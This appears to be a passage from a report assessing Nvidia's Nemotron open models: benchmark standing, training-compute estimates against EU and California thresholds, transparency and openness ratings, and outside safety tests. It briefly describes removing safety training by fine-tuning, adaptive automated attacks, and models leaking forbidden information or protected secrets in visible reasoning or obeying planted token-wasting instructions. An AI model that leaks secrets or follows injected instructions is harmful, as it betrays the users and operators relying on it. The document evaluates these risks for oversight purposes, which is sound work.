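Simkin and colleagues require a frontier model to exceed the most advanced models in existence, so a company's best model can fail the test because a rival's is better. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, combines nine tests into one score called the Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as of 17 November 2026. Taken literally, Nvidia's definition means GPT-6.2 Astra was not a frontier model.

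A looser reading would count any model that beats all the others at something, but then several models would qualify at once. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index on 27 October, six models led at least one of the nine tests. One of the six was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that was 12 points behind the leader overall.

On either reading, the standard rises whenever the leading models improve. Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's largest current model, correctly answers 86.7% of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024, answered about half correctly in OpenAI's own tests. A model like Ultra would probably have counted as a frontier model then, and the progress of other models since has not made it less capable of causing harm.

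Ranking models by capability, as the Future of Life Institute does, is less strict because a rater can include the second-best or tenth-best model. But a model's rank still depends on the other models, and the rater has to choose a cut-off.

Training compute is a fixed standard. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. California's SB-53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed a threshold, and a rival's new release doesn't change the answer. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

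### How far Nemotron trails

Ultra scores 12 on the current Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. The median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters is 24, and the two leading closed models both score above 60. Among models whose weights were public by late October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied for the highest score, 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out later, scored 46.

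The gap looked much smaller in June. On the day Nvidia released Ultra, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave it 47.7, the best score of any American open-weight model, and gave China's Kimi K2.6 53.9. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* reported that Claude Opus 4.8, then the leading closed model, scored 61. Artificial Analysis ran its June tests in partnership with Nvidia before the release.

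Ultra hasn't got worse since then. Rivals have released better models, and Artificial Analysis has replaced several tests with harder ones. The harder tests can widen a gap by themselves. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the last version of the old index and 12 points behind on the new one. So the fall from 47.7 to 12 is a poor measure of how much ground Nvidia has lost. The separate tests are more useful, because they show where Ultra is weak:

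| Test | What the model has to do | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Best score on 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software well enough for its maintainer to accept the change | 1.1% | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do programming tasks through a command line | 0.5% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research through a command line | 0% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
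| AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows in online business software | 3% | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Solve research-level physics problems | 15% | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions on reasoning and knowledge | 8.5% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

In its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia describes the model's accuracy as "on-par" with that of the best publicly available models, at up to six times the speed, and recommends it for long tasks that agents carry out on their own. Nvidia's reference page lists "frontier reasoning" among the model's uses. The accuracy claim was defensible on the tests of early 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with the model's near-zero scores on long programming and research tasks.

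Ultra may no longer be Nvidia's best model on every test. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two smaller models from the second half of the year. Nvidia trained the larger, Super, partly to imitate Ultra, then trained it further in software engineering. Super could be better than Ultra at programming, but it is unlikely to have closed a gap of about 50 points.

None of these tests directly measures whether a model is dangerous. Ultra's results make it unlikely that the model could carry out a long cyberattack without human help. They are less reassuring about someone who can do the practical work of chemistry and wants answers to a series of questions.

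### The compute calculation

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For each token, each active parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the model.

Only the active parameters count because Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small part of the network. It has about 550 billion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active for any one token. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The estimate is therefore:

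6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 66% of the EU threshold and 6.6% of California's. Someone who mistakenly used all the parameters would get about 6.7 × 10^25, almost seven times the EU threshold. Nvidia did most of the arithmetic in a four-bit number format, which requires less computing power per operation, but neither law reduces the count for low precision.

The true total is higher, because both laws also count computation beyond pretraining. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and SB-53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After pretraining, Nvidia trained Ultra to handle very long documents, fine-tuned it on examples and put it through reinforcement learning. It also trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models and used them to improve Ultra.

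Those later stages would have to add 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about half as much as pretraining used, to bring Ultra up to the EU threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model generates text and is then trained on it, which takes roughly eight operations per active parameter for each token (two for generation and six for training). Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 8 × 55 billion = 4.4 × 10^11 FLOP. To reach the threshold, Nvidia would have needed about 7.7 trillion tokens across Ultra and its teachers, assuming the teachers are equally large.

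Generating synthetic data adds little compute. Nvidia generated some of it with a Qwen model that has 22 billion active parameters. A trillion tokens from that model would take 2 × 22 billion × 1 trillion = 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain Ultra.

Ultra is therefore probably below the EU threshold and certainly far below California's. It is close enough to the EU threshold that Nvidia ought to publish its own figure for the model's total training compute.

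Nemotron-4 340B, the 2024 model on which Wang and colleagues scored Nvidia, is over the EU threshold. It uses all 340 billion of its parameters for every token, and Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia now considers Ultra its replacement but still publishes its older models, including this one.

The next generation could fall on either side. Reuters mentioned a trillion parameters for Nemotron 4, but that is a total parameter count, which isn't enough to tell. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical and assume the same 20 trillion tokens as Ultra.

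| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 184% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 66% | 7% |
| Trillion-parameter model, 10% active, like Ultra | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 120% | 12% |
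| Trillion-parameter model, 3.2% active, like Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | 20 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% | 4% |

To reach California's threshold, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens, more than eight times as many as Ultra used.

These figures support Simkin and colleagues' doubts about using compute to judge risk, since the threshold covers a 2024 model but probably not its better successor. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is another problem for compute thresholds. Nvidia distilled Nemotron 3.5 Super from Ultra for a trillion tokens. Training Super, which has 12 billion active parameters, took about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, and running Ultra took about 1.1 × 10^23. Together, that is less than 3% of Ultra's pretraining compute, so a small model can gain some of a large one's abilities while staying far below a threshold.

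But Nvidia's alternative has a worse problem for outsiders, who can't check how the company applies it. They can at least estimate compute from a technical report.

### Nvidia's position under the two laws

The EU threshold matters more to Nvidia than to a company that keeps its weights secret. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the model's training data and have a copyright policy. The AI Act excuses providers of models under a free and open licence from some other duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators, unless the models pose a systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

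Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. Nvidia would have a good case for Nemotron-4 340B, which is far behind today's leaders. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the Act. The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, and may consider how many businesses use it, among other factors. Wide adoption by European companies could therefore count toward designating Ultra, despite its low rank.

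The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which applies to Nvidia whether or not it signs the code. Nvidia was not among the first signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025, and it is unclear whether the company has signed since. Nvidia seems to be producing at least one of the documents that the Act requires, because its description of the base version of Ultra, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, refers to a public summary of the training data. That reference doesn't show whether the summary meets the EU's requirements.

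California requires developers to publish a safety framework if they have trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Nvidia earned that much in less than half a day last quarter, so it can avoid the requirement only by staying below the compute threshold. Ultra would have needed about 15 times as much compute to reach it. However, the law also covers a model still in training if the developer intends to pass the threshold, and outsiders can't see what Nvidia is training now.

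It is also unclear whether Nvidia has published anything specifically for SB-53, or has told anyone that the law doesn't apply to it. Its Frontier AI Risk Assessment took effect in August 2025, a month before the governor signed the law. Nvidia states there that it has no frontier models under development, but it uses a different definition from the law's, so the statement doesn't settle whether it has any under SB-53. If Nvidia trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that was slightly worse than Anthropic's best, it would have a frontier model under California law but not under its own policy.

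Nvidia says Nemotron 4 will be built on a base model that it is developing with Mistral AI. SB-53 counts the compute for both the original training run and later modifications, so Nvidia couldn't stay below the threshold just by counting its own share of the training.

### Whether a trailing model matters less

Raters who concentrate on the leading models have a reasonable argument. People who want help with an attack will prefer the most capable model they can get, so a weaker one adds little to what they already have. Dangerous abilities also tend to appear first in the leading models, which gives governments and other developers some warning before trailing models catch up.

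The argument is weaker if the leading models are closed. Anthropic can refuse requests to Claude Fable 5.2, ban users and add new filters after release. An attacker it blocks may have to use a worse model that nobody supervises. The better comparison for Ultra is therefore with other models that anyone can download.

Ultra does not stand out in that comparison either. Kimi K2.6 was ahead of it in June, and several downloadable models were far ahead by the autumn. The best defence of Nvidia's current releases is that a capable attacker would lose very little if Nvidia withdrew Ultra. That defence works even if the models count as frontier, but only while other companies keep publishing stronger ones, and each of those companies could make the same excuse by pointing to its rivals.

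Nvidia also can't withdraw a model after releasing it. Its Nemotron models had over 50 million downloads in the year to April 2026, and Nvidia lists 18 outside companies that host them. If researchers found a serious danger a year after release, Nvidia could only publish a warning, while OpenAI could quickly withdraw a closed model.

Anyone can also change the model. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how Nemotron 3 Super was retrained on about 712 million tokens to make Jupiter-N, a version with added knowledge of Wales and British culture. Nvidia used about 28,000 times as many tokens to pretrain Ultra. Changing a model for a harmful purpose can take just as little training.

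Safety training is no harder to change. In *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), Nvidia's partner Scale AI reported that it made Nemotron models better at declining harmful requests while still completing similar legitimate ones. Each round of training took little computing power, and the models kept their general abilities. Someone with the opposite aim could train a model on examples of complying with harmful requests. With Ultra, an attacker may not need to do that, because Nvidia also publishes the base version, from before the company trained it to behave as an assistant.

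Tests at release can also underestimate what people will later get a model to do. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at its low effort setting and 58 at its highest, with no change to its weights. Better software for running agents could likewise improve the performance of an old copy of Ultra. A developer that can't recall its model has to account for such improvements when it decides whether to publish, while a closed developer can wait to see whether they happen.

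Ranking companies by how capable their models are helps decide which to study first, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular release is safe. A new ability in a leading model can warn of what other models may soon do, but the warning only helps if trailing developers act on it, for example by testing their own models for the same ability.

This matters more for Nemotron 4. If it comes close to the best downloadable models, Nvidia can no longer argue that attackers already have something better. A model can also be dangerous in one field while trailing overall, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead on a programming test suggests. Nvidia is building Nemotron 4 Super with data and expertise from its coalition, which recently added cybersecurity companies. Their contributions may well help defenders, but they could also make the model better at finding flaws that attackers could exploit. An outside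 tester would need to check for this before Nvidia releases the weights.

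## Transparency and openness ratings of Nvidia's models

Nvidia publishes training data and recipes that most of its rivals keep secret, so it should do better in ratings of disclosure than in ratings of safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest of these ratings, has never scored Nvidia, which declined to take part in the December 2025 edition. The Openness Index, a newer rating by Artificial Analysis, gives one of Nvidia's models 83 out of 100, and no other company's model ranks higher. But this index covers much less than the Transparency Index, and none of its criteria concern risk testing.

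### How the transparency index works

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects | Average score |
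|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, the people who produce it, computing power, energy, methods, cost | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Size and design, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Users and uses, incidents, rules on use, accountability | 17.8 |

Companies earn points for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. A company that discloses low pay for its data workers gets the same point as one that discloses high pay. A company can also get a point for admitting that it lacks a piece of information, as long as it names the supplier that has it.

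The researchers score each company on its flagship model. They ask the company to write a report answering all 100 questions, and two researchers mark it independently. In 2025 the two researchers agreed on 89.4% of the marks, compared with 75.6% in the study of the White House commitments. Companies can contest their marks or publish more information before the results come out, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

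IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse, and most companies that were scored in both years did lose points. But the two averages are hard to compare, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added four companies that all scored below average.

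### Why Nvidia has no score

Nvidia was not among the ten companies in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) list the 19 developers they contacted for the second edition, and Nvidia isn't one of them. They wanted prominent models from a varied set of companies but don't explain individual omissions. Nvidia's is understandable, since the second edition came out in May 2024, a month before Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, its first very large model of the kind the index covers.

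In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, this time including Nvidia. Seven agreed to write reports. Nvidia declined, as did 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere and Microsoft, while Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply.

A company that refused to take part could still be scored. The researchers wrote the reports themselves for six companies that had not submitted one. They chose xAI and Anthropic because their models were among the most advanced, DeepSeek and Alibaba as the leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe. Nvidia fitted none of those descriptions, so it could avoid a score by refusing.

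Wan and colleagues report some of the reasons that companies gave for declining, but don't say which company gave each one. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it was too busy. Selling to businesses is a weak reason, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Nvidia would find it hard to argue that it is not an AI developer, although it might describe itself as a chip company first.

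A 2025 score would have been a poor guide to Nvidia's current models. The researchers assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, when Nvidia's main language models were still modified versions of Meta's Llama. Nvidia says it moved away from Llama completely that August. Nvidia could have described its own changes to Llama, but Meta held the information about the original training data. Nvidia trained the main Nemotron 3 models from scratch, so it doesn't depend on Meta for that information.

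The public probably lost some information when Nvidia declined to take part. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers taking part in the 2024 edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Nvidia already publishes a lot about its data, so most of its new disclosures would probably have concerned matters such as energy, labour and risk testing.

### Open weights and low scores

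Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. Five of the 13 companies had a flagship with open weights. Of these, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the best-known open developers, averaged 30. The eight companies that keep their flagship's weights secret averaged about 35.

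Only one of the 100 indicators covers whether the weights are public. Publishing them makes a few others easy to meet, because anyone who downloads a model can see its size and design. But the weights don't show which books the developer trained the model on, how much electricity the training took or who tested the model for dangerous abilities. The developer has to disclose that information separately, and a company can release weights to win users without disclosing it.

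IBM is probably the best comparison for Nvidia. Both are large American companies that publish model weights and sell to businesses, and both signed the White House commitments on the same day. IBM met six indicators that no other company met. Its score suggests that a company in Nvidia's position could answer nearly all the questions if it chose to.

Nvidia discloses more about its data than most of the companies in the index. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 upstream points, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none. It is harder to tell whether Nvidia is equally open about the other two domains.

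### Ten indicators applied to Nemotron

The table applies ten of the indicators to Nvidia's recent disclosures. It uses the technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra where possible, because Ultra is Nvidia's largest current model and would be a natural choice of flagship. The table is an illustration rather than a score, because ten hand-picked indicators can't represent all 100 and the index's researchers might interpret some of them differently.

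| Indicator | What the index asks | What Nvidia has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Data size | How much data did the developer use? | 20 trillion tokens in Ultra's pretraining |
| Domain composition | What kinds of data, and in what shares? | A breakdown into 19 categories |
| Synthetic data sources | What are the largest sources of machine-made data? | Names of models that generated it, including several of Alibaba's Qwen models |
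| External data access | Can outsiders get the data directly? | Over 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data, much of it under a restrictive licence |
| Data labour | What are data workers paid, where do they live and what protects them? | Sizes and licences of the datasets in Nvidia's *LLM Info*, but nothing there about workers |
| Training compute | How much did the final training run use? | Enough to estimate pretraining, but no total among its key statistics |
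| Energy | How much did training use? | No figure among its key statistics |
| Train-test overlap | How much of the test material was also in the training data? | An assurance that it kept test questions out of the process for generating some practice data |
| Amount of usage | How much do people use the model? | About 52 million calls to Ultra in 30 days on Nvidia's own service |
| External risk evaluation | Which outside parties did the developer hire to assess risks? | Tests of two smaller models by a partner, Scale AI |

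Nvidia does well on the data indicators. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that filtered and machine-written web text made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining, which favoured variety, and about 38% in the second, which favoured quality. It names many of the other sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and a collection of PDF files. It also explains why Nvidia generated particular synthetic datasets and, for several of them, measures the effect. For example, adding legal material to the training of a smaller Nemotron model raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7.

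It is less clear whether Nvidia would get the point for compute. Nvidia gives enough detail for readers to estimate the pretraining compute, but that is not quite the same as disclosing it. AI21 Labs disclosed actual figures in 2024, reporting 6 × 10^23 operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, but had stopped doing so by the 2025 edition.

Nvidia should be able to earn the energy point easily. A developer that rents computers may not know how much electricity they use, so the index lets the developer name its supplier instead. Nvidia designs the chips and the complete systems, so it would have a weaker excuse for not knowing. It also promotes Nemotron as efficient, and publishing the measured energy used in training would let customers check part of that claim.

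The indicator on overlap concerns whether a model has already seen the tests on which its developer reports results. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index met it. Nvidia generated practice questions modelled on the training portions of many public benchmarks and left out the portions reserved for testing. In an experiment with an earlier Nemotron model, adding this kind of data raised its score on the science test GPQA from 30.8 to 41.9, but its mathematics average only from 87.6 to 87.9.

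The gain on GPQA may reflect better scientific reasoning, familiarity with that style of question, or both. Nvidia deserves credit for publishing the experiment, since it could have hidden the effect by leaving it out. But excluding test questions from one process doesn't show how many of them, or close copies, reached the model through 20 trillion tokens of other text, and the indicator requires a measurement of that overlap.

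Nvidia is more open about usage than one might expect. Besides the calls to Ultra, it counted about 65 million to Super, 12 million to Nano and 8 million to Nano Omni over the same 30 days to August 2026. *LLM Info*, which Nvidia seems to have written mainly for chatbots to read, even separates customers deploying Nemotron from those only "exploring" it. But Nvidia has no comparable count for the companies that run downloaded copies. The number of calls also doesn't show what people used the models for, which the index covers in a separate indicator.

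Nvidia may have published information on the subjects where the table has gaps. Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found something that the human researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the humans found something that the agent had missed on eight. Nvidia spreads its disclosures over technical reports, model cards, code repositories and blog posts, so an outside search could easily miss some and would be much less reliable than a report written by Nvidia.

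### The Openness Index

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the Openness Index on 1 December 2025 because people tend to call a model "open" or "closed" based only on its weights. The index also covers licences, training data and methods. Artificial Analysis bases its ratings on what developers have published, so a company can't avoid a rating by not filling in a form.

Artificial Analysis awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a score out of 100. In its ranking of 5 December 2026, fourteen models share first place with 89. Nvidia's highest-rated model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, comes next with 83.

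| Element | Maximum | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Each of the fourteen leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for the weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access to training data | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Licence for training data | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Description of methods | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training code and its licence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 15 | 16 |

Fifteenth place understates how well Nvidia did, because the fourteen entries above it come from three organisations: the Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit in Seattle), the Swiss AI Initiative, and the Institute of Foundation Models (part of a university in Abu Dhabi). Three of those entries are the same model at different effort settings. Nvidia ranks fourth by organisation, behind research bodies that don't have to make money from their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only companies, so it would not score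 any of the three.

Nvidia scores one point below the leaders on access to training data and matches them on the other elements. For access to training data, a 2 means that a developer has disclosed the full mix of data and shared a substantial part of it, while a 3 requires the developer to share all of it.

Artificial Analysis gave an earlier model, Nemotron Nano 9B v2, a score of 67 when the index launched. The difference is three of the 18 points. Part of it may come from Nvidia's move to OpenMDW, a permissive Linux Foundation licence, for its newer models.

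The rating applies to individual models, not to the company. Artificial Analysis warns that a developer who builds on another developer's model may lose points for whatever that developer withheld. This could lower the score of Bolt E4B, which Nvidia made from Google's Gemma, even though Nvidia's own training methods are the same.

Artificial Analysis partnered with Nvidia to test Ultra, which is a reason for some caution. But it publishes its rubric and bases its marks on public documents, so anyone can check them for favouritism. The mark for the data licence deserves the most scrutiny.

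### The licence on the training data

Most of the data Nvidia publishes for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools, comes under a licence that lets people reuse and share it if they credit the source. Several of its main pretraining collections come under the much stricter NVIDIA Data Agreement for Model Training, and users must apply for access to them.

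Nvidia lists the restrictions in *LLM Info*:

- Users may use the data only to train their own AI systems internally.
- They may not share it with anyone else.
- Nvidia doesn't grant rights to any copyrighted material in the data or take responsibility for clearing it.
- Nvidia can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, after which users have 14 days to delete every copy and must certify that they have done so.

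Super VL gets 1 out of 3 for its pretraining data licence, the same as the fourteen leaders. A 1 is meant for data that people may use commercially if they give credit, which doesn't describe an agreement that Nvidia can cancel and that forbids sharing. The rubric has no level for such a licence, and Artificial Analysis picks the level that fits best. If it applied the 1 to these collections, the mark looks generous. A 0 for pretraining would lower the averaged licence mark from 1 to 0.5, the total from 15 to 14.5 and the score from 83 to 81.

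The practical problem is larger than the small change in the score suggests. Read literally, the agreement forbids using or keeping the data for anything except training, so researchers may not search it for dangerous biological information, private details or copyrighted books. Yet Nvidia promotes Nemotron to regulated industries partly by saying they can inspect where the training data came from. Nvidia could solve this by adding a clause that allows audits and research.

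Cancellation is also a problem for science. If Nvidia ended the agreement after a team had published a study of the data, the team would have to delete its copy, and other researchers might be unable to repeat the work. Nvidia may have good reasons for keeping this power, such as the need to withdraw material after a copyright claim, but it could reserve the right to recall only particular files.

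These terms are easy to overlook. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, describes Ultra's weights, data and code as freely available under OpenMDW. Nvidia has added to the confusion by calling Nemotron "truly open source" on its product page. It corrects this in *LLM Info*, explaining that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of "open source", has not approved either of the main Nemotron licences. Nvidia recommends "open weights" or "open model" instead.

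### Risk testing and use

None of the six elements in the Openness Index concerns risk, so a developer could get all 18 points without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. The index also leaves out energy, data workers, users and incidents. It covers roughly a quarter of the indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, mostly those on data and methods, which are Nvidia's strongest areas.

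Artificial Analysis doesn't present the index as a measure of safety. It acknowledges that safety can be a reason to withhold information and says it does not assume any score is "optimal". Customers could mistake 83 out of 100 for a general mark for responsible behaviour, especially since Nvidia has no grade in the main safety index to compare it with.

A developer scores higher under some of the criteria for giving up control. Nvidia gets full marks for a licence without meaningful limits on use. But the licence of Nemotron-4 340B listed prohibited uses, and Wang and colleagues counted that in Nvidia's favour when they scored its White House commitments. The same clause can therefore help a company in one rating and hurt it in another, though it probably does little to stop a determined attacker, who can ignore it.

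Nvidia discloses much less about risk than about training data. The main sections of the Ultra report cover pretraining, post-training, quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory) and inference (running the finished model). Ultra's reinforcement learning included safety, but the report has no separate section on risk testing. It is easier to find out how the model learned to classify contract clauses than whether anyone measured how much it would help a novice make a pathogen.

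On 1 December 2026, Scale AI published tests of two smaller models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and a version of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt with about 74 billion parameters, before and after giving them extra safety training. One test, FORTRESS, uses 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that look similar. A lower score is better on both halves.

| Test | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning: FORTRESS risk score, reasoning on | 25.8 | 15.3 |
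| Lightning: FORTRESS risk score, reasoning off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Lightning: FORTRESS over-refusal score, reasoning on | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Bolt: inappropriate requests to profile people that it declined | 8% | 59% |
| Bolt: planted instructions to waste tokens that it ignored | 47% | 93% |

The "before" column matters most for judging Nvidia because it describes the models without Scale AI's extra training. Lightning's risk score more than doubles when the user turns off its reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers. Any user can do this with a single setting, and many will because it makes answers faster and cheaper. Bolt complied with most requests to sort people by traits such as guessed religion or national origin. Neither weakness affects a model's openness score.

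Scale AI says it picked areas where open models scored poorly or had no public test, so the results don't show how safe Nemotron is overall. The results would probably not earn Nvidia the transparency index's point for risk evaluation either. To earn that point, a developer must test a model before release and publish the results at release, but Scale AI published its Lightning results almost four months after the model came out.

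The cloud company Ubicloud compared Ultra with Claude Opus 4.8 and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Claude did better than all three on standard safety tests, and its advantage was clearer when an automated attacker adapted to each model's replies. Ubicloud attributes part of the gap to the open models' visible reasoning. An open model sometimes wrote the forbidden information, or a secret it was supposed to protect, in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer, so tests that grade only the final answer miss the leak.

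Ubicloud's finding points to a risk in showing users a model's reasoning. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers a point for showing it, and the Openness Index takes a point from closed models whose developers hide some of it. Visible reasoning helps researchers understand why a model behaves as it does, but it can also give an attacker information left out of the final answer. Nvidia can't filter the reasoning of a downloaded copy, so it would have to train the model not to include that information in its reasoning.

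Defenders of open models argue that openness is a form of safety because outsiders can test a model without asking permission. This is partly true. Scale AI could retrain Nemotron because it had the weights, and a bank or hospital can run private tests that a closed developer would never see. But publishing a model makes it better understood only if people examine it, and Ubicloud notes that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist".

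Nvidia leaves much of the testing of its models to its customers. In its documentation for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia tells them that repeated testing of both the separate parts and the complete system is essential before deployment. This is sensible because a customer knows how it will use the model and Nvidia doesn't. But a small company can't be expected to run expert tests for biological or cyber risks, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of customers to repeat a test that Nvidia could run once.

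Nvidia now has a convenient way to publish such results, because Model Risk Bench includes tests for each category of risk it covers. Nvidia could report each new Nemotron model's scores, with reasoning on and off, in its model card on release day, starting with Nemotron 4 Super in 2027.

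## How Nvidia is assessed as a chip supplier

Ratings of AI companies barely cover the data centre business that brings in 93% of Nvidia's revenue. Other organisations rate Nvidia as a hardware company, but mostly examine how its suppliers treat their workers. Few have looked at who buys the chips or what the buyers do with them.

### Workers, rights and digital inclusion

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, so its scores in benchmarks of hardware companies depend largely on how it supervises its manufacturers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, runs KnowTheChain, which scores large companies on their efforts to prevent forced labour in their supply chains. The World Benchmarking Alliance, another non-profit, scores companies on human rights and on digital inclusion, which covers how much they help people access technology and use it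 safely.

| Benchmark | Nvidia's result | Does it measure AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| KnowTheChain, 2020 | 31 out of 100 | No |
| KnowTheChain, 2022 | 27th of 60 | No |
| KnowTheChain, 2025 | 11 out of 100 | No |
| Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, 2022 | 14.2 out of 100 | No |
| Digital Inclusion Benchmark, 2020 | 1.06 out of 2, 22nd of 100 | No, though it looked for ethical AI principles |
| Digital Inclusion Benchmark, 2026 | Outside the top ten of 200 | No, though one indicator covers ethical AI |

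The 2025 KnowTheChain benchmark assessed 45 of the largest technology manufacturers on recruitment, purchasing, monitoring and workers' right to organise. Computing's *Tech industry is failing to root out forced labour in supply chains* (2025) explains that the researchers sent questionnaires, read what companies had published, and let the companies respond to the first findings. Nvidia scored 11, which was well below the average of 20 but normal for a chip company. Broadcom and Infineon scored 8, Texas Instruments 12 and Qualcomm 14. Samsung, which makes phones as well as chips, had the highest score, 61. Every company got zero for its response to allegations of forced labour, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *2025 KnowTheChain ICT benchmark* (2025).

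The fall in Nvidia's score from 31 to 11 doesn't prove that it now does less. Cole (2026) writes in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* that KnowTheChain now puts more emphasis on practice, where companies usually do worse than on policy. Nvidia dropped seven places in KnowTheChain's 2022 edition, but KnowTheChain's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVIDIA)* (2022) also credited it with some improvements, including an annual assessment of forced-labour risk.

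These scores have the same weakness as SaferAI's, because they depend on what companies disclose. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NVIDIA Corporation*, which collects the company's results, warns that suppliers and workers have not verified the information. For the 2025 edition, the researchers interviewed 29 migrant workers at 16 sites in Taiwan, but they are a tiny sample of the people who make electronics for 45 companies.

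The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2022 Company Scoresheet* (2022) assesses Nvidia as "Supply Chain only". Nvidia got 3.1 of the 10 points for policies and governance, but only 1.4 of the 25 for building respect for human rights into its management and checking for risks. One passage concerns customers, citing Nvidia's promise in its human rights policy that a team from several disciplines will evaluate whether people could use each new product in ways that conflict with the policy.

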